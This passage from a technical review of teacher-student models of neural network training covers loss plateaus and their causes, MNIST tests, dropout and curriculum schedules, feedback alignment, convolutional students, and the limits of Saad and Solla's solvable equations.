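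The inputs alone can cause such a difference. When Yoshida and Okada trained the same two-unit student on a teacher's labels for iris measurements, MNIST images and Gaussian inputs, the loss curves differed dramatically. The average input variance is about 15.9 for the iris data and 0.112 for MNIST, so MNIST plateaus may be too long and too low to notice. If every input direction had MNIST's average variance, differences between two hidden units would take about 380 passes through the 60,000 images to grow by a factor of $e$ at $\eta=0.1$. But the variance of real images differs greatly between directions, which shortens the plateau. An MNIST run without a visible plateau may therefore still be on a long, low one or may have left it almost at once, and the loss curve alone cannot show which.

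Plateaus also depend on architecture. Yoshida and Okada cite a 2017 result that skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, remove the degenerate points in weight space that cause plateaus. In earlier work, they found that networks with several outputs have milder plateaus. Neither feature alone determines whether a plateau appears.

### Other reasons for a loss to stall

Saad and Solla's model predicts a loss that stalls and then drops, but several mechanisms produce this pattern. In the model, the student approaches a saddle that exists because its units are interchangeable, and it leaves once small differences between the units have grown exponentially.

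Other symmetries can create the same kind of saddle. Mori and Weber trained a student that slides a single filter along the input. When the student's filter was wider than the teacher's, the teacher's filter could fit inside it at several places. A random starting filter has almost the same overlaps as its mirror image, and training preserves this symmetry, so the student stalled at a symmetric point. It escaped after a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of features per position. A student whose filter was as wide as the teacher's never stalled.

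The structure of the target can also produce steps in the loss. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* describes work by Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues on targets whose parts build on one another. If the target is $y_1+y_1y_2$, a student with no overlap with either teacher vector receives a signal only about $\mathbf B_1$. Once it has learned that direction, the product $y_1y_2$ also gives it a signal about $\mathbf B_2$. The loss falls in steps as the student moves from saddle to saddle, even without interchangeable units.

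Saad and Solla's equations cannot produce grokking, a form of abrupt learning in which a network fits its training set perfectly but learns to solve new problems only much later. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, can show this delay on arithmetic problems. The equations assume that the student never sees an example twice, so it has no fixed training set to fit first.

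A smooth loss curve does not rule out abrupt learning. A graded teacher, whose units have different strengths, produces a separate drop in the loss for each unit. With thousands of units, the drops would come at different times and each would be small, so the total loss could look smooth. The smooth average loss of a large language model is therefore weak evidence against specialisation.

One way to tell the mechanisms apart is to change the starting weights and measure how long the stall lasts.

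| Cause of the stall | What ends it | Effect of making the initial overlaps or differences ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable hidden units | Differences between units grow exponentially | Adds a fixed time, about $50/\eta$ for three erf units |
| Mirror symmetry of a filter that is too wide | Differences between the two ends grow exponentially | Adds a fixed time |
| Single-unit target with information exponent 3, small learning rate | The overlap with the teacher grows, slowly at first | Makes the stall about ten times longer |
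| Label noise at a constant learning rate | Lowering the learning rate | None |

Comparing the hidden units' weight vectors is another way to check whether a stall in training is the plateau the model predicts, and it needs no teacher. On the three-unit plateau, with squared lengths of 0.24 and mutual overlaps of 0.2, the cosine between two student vectors is 0.83. It is near zero at a random start and again after specialisation. In a narrow network, a stall during which the hidden units stay dissimilar therefore probably has another cause. The check fails in very wide networks, where the overlaps between units remain tiny on the plateau. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt describe finding signatures of the learning stages without a known teacher as a broader challenge for the field.

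### MNIST images with a teacher's labels

In the most direct check on real data, Goldt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian inputs with MNIST images but still used a teacher to generate the labels. The teacher had four units, the label noise was $\sigma=0.1$ and the learning rate was $\eta=0.1$. The final losses of students of different sizes agreed well with those in the Gaussian case.

The theory gives a reason to expect this agreement even though pixels are strongly correlated. Along an input direction with variance $\lambda$, gradient descent removes weight error and label noise adds it, both at rates proportional to $\lambda$. The variance cancels, so at small learning rates the squared weight error ends up the same in every direction. The final loss then depends on the covariance mainly through the average variance. The experiment confirmed this balance late in training, but it did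 not test the plateau, specialisation or training time, which depend much more on the covariance.

In practice, large networks often generalise well even when they have enough weights to memorise their training data. In the online model with fixed output weights and noisy labels, however, every surplus unit adds error. Goldt and colleagues also tested whether this result depends on unlimited data by training students on fixed sets of examples from a four-unit teacher, with $N=784$.

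- With $50N$ examples, or 39,200, the student with four units still had the lowest loss.
- With $4N$ examples, the best nonlinear students had more units than the teacher. This set has 3,136 examples, exactly as many as the weights of a four-unit student.
- Linear students did best with a single unit in both cases.

Stopping each run at its lowest loss left this pattern unchanged. Large students thus seem to do worse only when data is plentiful, as the online equations assume. These results come from simulations in which a teacher still generated the data.

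### Dropout and training schedules

Practitioners use dropout mainly to stop a network from overfitting a fixed training set. The online model has no such set, so Mori and Mignacco's equations isolate dropout's other benefit, which is to make the hidden units' errors less correlated.

This benefit depends on the learning rate. In Mori and Mignacco's main example, where $\eta=1$, the best level of dropout makes the loss fall 1.6 times as fast at first for a student that starts from zero weights. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.59 without dropout makes it fall 1.9 times as fast. When they optimise both settings together, the best choice for the start of training is no dropout.

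Later in training, the best dropout level depends on the noise. With little noise, little or no dropout is best throughout. With $\sigma=1$, dropout heavy enough to prevent specialisation gives a lower loss than light dropout that permits it. Mori and Mignacco checked these predictions against simulations of the same two-layer model.

*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* extends Saad and Rattray's method for optimising the learning rate over a whole run, so that other training settings can also vary during training. One such setting is the order in which a student sees easy and hard examples. When only the order is optimised, going from easy to hard and back to easy can beat both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy. This order balances alignment with the teacher against the growth of irrelevant weight components. When the learning rate is optimised too, easy-to-hard becomes the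 best order, and the learning rate rises at the start and drops sharply when the hard examples begin.

In the model, the best dropout schedule is to train the full network first and start dropping units when the student's alignment with the teacher stops improving. Practitioners had already proposed such schedules on empirical grounds, so the theory explains a known technique. It does not yet give a usable rule for when to start dropout, because nobody can measure alignment with a teacher in a practical network.

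Other researchers have applied the equations to transfer learning and reinforcement learning. Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco combined them with control theory for continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks and tends to forget the earlier ones. Their method calculates which task to train on at each moment.

### Learning without backpropagation

The clearest case of researchers deriving a result from the equations and then finding it in deeper networks is in work on feedback alignment. Backpropagation, the usual training method, sends the output error back through the same weights that produced the output. Direct feedback alignment sends the error to each layer through fixed random weights. This lets all layers update in parallel and is more plausible as a model of the brain. It can train transformers but fails on convolutional networks.

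Refinetti, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2021), in *Align, then memorise*, extended Saad and Solla's equations to this rule for a two-layer student with trainable output weights. The predicted loss agreed with a single simulation at $N=500$. The student's output weights first turn towards the random feedback weights, which makes the updates point in nearly the right direction. This alignment peaks when the loss reaches its plateau, and the output weights then move away from the feedback weights to fit the teacher.

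An erf student can do both because $g(-x)=-g(x)$. Reversing the signs of a hidden unit's weight vector and its output weight leaves the output unchanged, so there are many equally good solutions. Feedback alignment selects the one closest to the feedback weights. A ReLU student lacks this freedom, because reversing its weight vector changes the function. It needs at least $M$ feedback weights with the same sign as the teacher's output weights. With two teacher units, random feedback weights meet this condition in 25% of cases for two student units, 50% for three and 96% for eight. (The formula that Refinetti and colleagues print adds up the wrong terms, but these values follow from the condition they state.)

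They then trained networks with four layers of weights and 100 units per hidden layer on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, using the real labels. Two networks that started from different random weights but shared the same feedback weights ended up with similar weights. The cosine between their full sets of weights was between 0.5 and 1, compared with at most 0.01 under backpropagation. Alignment again rose and then fell, and it did so layer by layer from the bottom up, an order that a model with one hidden layer cannot show. In a ReLU network on CIFAR10 with 10% of the labels shuffled, the second layer's alignment peaked after about 1,000 passes through the data and the third layer's after about 2,000.

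Refinetti and colleagues also suggest why convolutional networks fail to train with random feedback. The networks' weight matrices repeat the same few filter values and contain many zeros, so they cannot align with the feedback. This explanation comes from a separate analysis of deep linear networks.

Srinivasan, Mignacco and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback*, studied PEPITA, a learning rule with no backward pass. The network processes each input twice, the second time with the output error mixed into the input through a random matrix, and learns from the difference between the two passes. Because the change to the input is small, the rule is almost the same as feedback alignment with feedback weights that change during training. This approximation closely matched the full rule on MNIST with 1,024 hidden units. Srinivasan and colleagues also derived equations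 for the approximation in the style of Saad and Solla, and these matched simulations with two hidden units and $N=500$. The loss stayed on a plateau until the output weights aligned with the feedback, at about $\alpha=100$. The equations themselves were not tested on real data.

### Convolutional and locally connected networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so it has both locality (each unit sees only a small patch) and weight sharing (all positions use the same weights). To separate the two, Mori and Weber compared a convolutional student with a locally connected student, whose units see the same patches but each have their own weights. The teacher is a convolutional network with one filter. The input has $P$ positions with $D$ features each. The equations are exact for large $D$, and simulations with $D=1{,}000$ matched them.

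If the positions are uncorrelated, the convolutional student follows the same loss curve as the locally connected one, but $P$ times faster. Each example gives the shared filter $P$ corrections, one per position, while each filter in the locally connected student gets only one. The factor of $P$ is exact even at large learning rates, where the noise from single examples matters.

Correlated positions reduce this advantage. If every pair of positions has correlation $c$ and the labels are noisy, the ratio of the two final losses at the same small learning rate is

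$$\frac{\epsilon_g^{\rm conv}}{\epsilon_g^{\rm local}}=1+\frac{\sqrt3\,(P-1)\,c}{\sqrt{4-c^2}}$$

for a teacher filter with $T=1$. With six positions and $c=0.5$, the convolutional student's final loss is 3.2 times higher. All its positions share the errors of a single filter, so similar inputs produce similar errors, which add up.

If each student uses its own best constant learning rate for a given length of training, the locally connected student performs better in short runs with strong correlations, and the convolutional student performs better in long runs. Mori and Weber cite a 2019 experiment that does not fit this pattern well, because the convolutional constraint helped mainly early in training. The comparison is indirect, since that experiment compared convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which also lack locality. Testing both of Mori and Weber's architectures on photographs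 would be more informative, especially since correlations in photographs weaken with distance, whereas the model makes them equal for all pairs.

### What the model leaves out

In a deep network, the inputs to every layer above the first are generally not Gaussian, and their covariance shifts as the layers below train. Equations for a fixed input distribution therefore do not apply to these layers.

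An attention layer, the main component of a language model, averages information over the words of a text, using weights that depend on those words. Its output is therefore not a sum of functions of single dot products, which is the form Saad and Solla's averages require. But the layer's parallel heads are interchangeable, like hidden units, and identical heads receive identical updates, so a symmetric saddle can exist there too. This does not mean that language models spend any time near one.

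**Adaptive optimisers.** Adam, a standard optimiser for large networks, divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's gradient. The update then no longer points along the input, so the simple formulas for $\Delta R$ and $\Delta Q$ fail. The typical size of $\delta_i$ is 0.80 for a student with zero weights and a three-unit teacher, and 0.14 on the plateau. As a rough estimate, Adam with one example per step would therefore raise the effective learning rate about sixfold on the plateau, which should shorten it. But it would not reproduce the main advantage of natural gradient descent, which magnifies the steps that separate two similar units. Adam can't do this because it rescales each weight individually, and separating two units changes the same weights as moving them together.

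**Cross-entropy loss.** Classifiers and language models minimise the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct answer. This loss does not expand into products of two activations, so the arcsine formula does not apply. A network that already classifies every example correctly can lower this loss further by lengthening its weight vectors, so training has no fixed point like the exact copy of a teacher. Mori and Weber suggest classification as an interesting extension of their work.

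A random teacher's weights are unrelated to the structure of the inputs. In real data, digits are recognisable because their pixels are related to their labels, and the MNIST check removed this relation. A practical target may also be too complex for any small network to represent, whereas Saad and Solla's unrealisable case covers only a student with slightly fewer units than the teacher, all of the same kind. Images and text probably contain a long tail of ever weaker regularities, which graded teachers approximate better, but still crudely.

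**Repeated examples.** Seeing each example only once is unrealistic for image classification but close to practice for large language models, which, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt note, use most inputs only once or twice. Later work they cite found that a two-layer network that reuses examples can learn directions with an information exponent above two much faster than online SGD. Researchers had first expected the example counts set by the exponent to hold for repeated examples too. When an example is used a second time, the student's activation already contains a correction proportional to the label, so the next update contains the square of the label, which can lower the exponent as described earlier. The effect is probably weaker in the large batches of language-model training, where each text contributes little to a step.

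### The case for and against solvable models

Goldt and colleagues use the model to test whether large networks succeed because SGD favours solutions that generalise well, as some researchers think. They find that larger students can do worse, better or equally well under the same SGD, depending on the activation function and on which layers learn. One well-understood counterexample is enough to refute the claim that SGD alone explains this success, even if it does not resemble a practical network.

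Experimenters can also use solvable models to decide what to measure. Refinetti and colleagues' analysis of two-layer networks showed that feedback alignment selects one solution out of many, which gave them a reason to compare the final weights of separately trained deep networks.

The main evidence against the model as a guide to practical networks is the gap between theory and practice that Yoshida and Okada set out to explain. The long plateau found in 1995 depends on equal input variances, equal teacher units, the absence of biases and an extremely symmetric start. Calculations within the model cannot be used to determine which of its idealisations matter for a given practical network, so each prediction has to be tested separately outside the model. Apart from the work on feedback alignment, few of the applications described here include such a test.

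Zhou, Barbier and Goldt raise a more basic doubt, because the simple description of their wide networks fails exactly when hidden units begin to pick out individual features of the target. They leave open when a few order parameters can describe how large systems learn useful representations and when the dynamics are "irreducibly complex".
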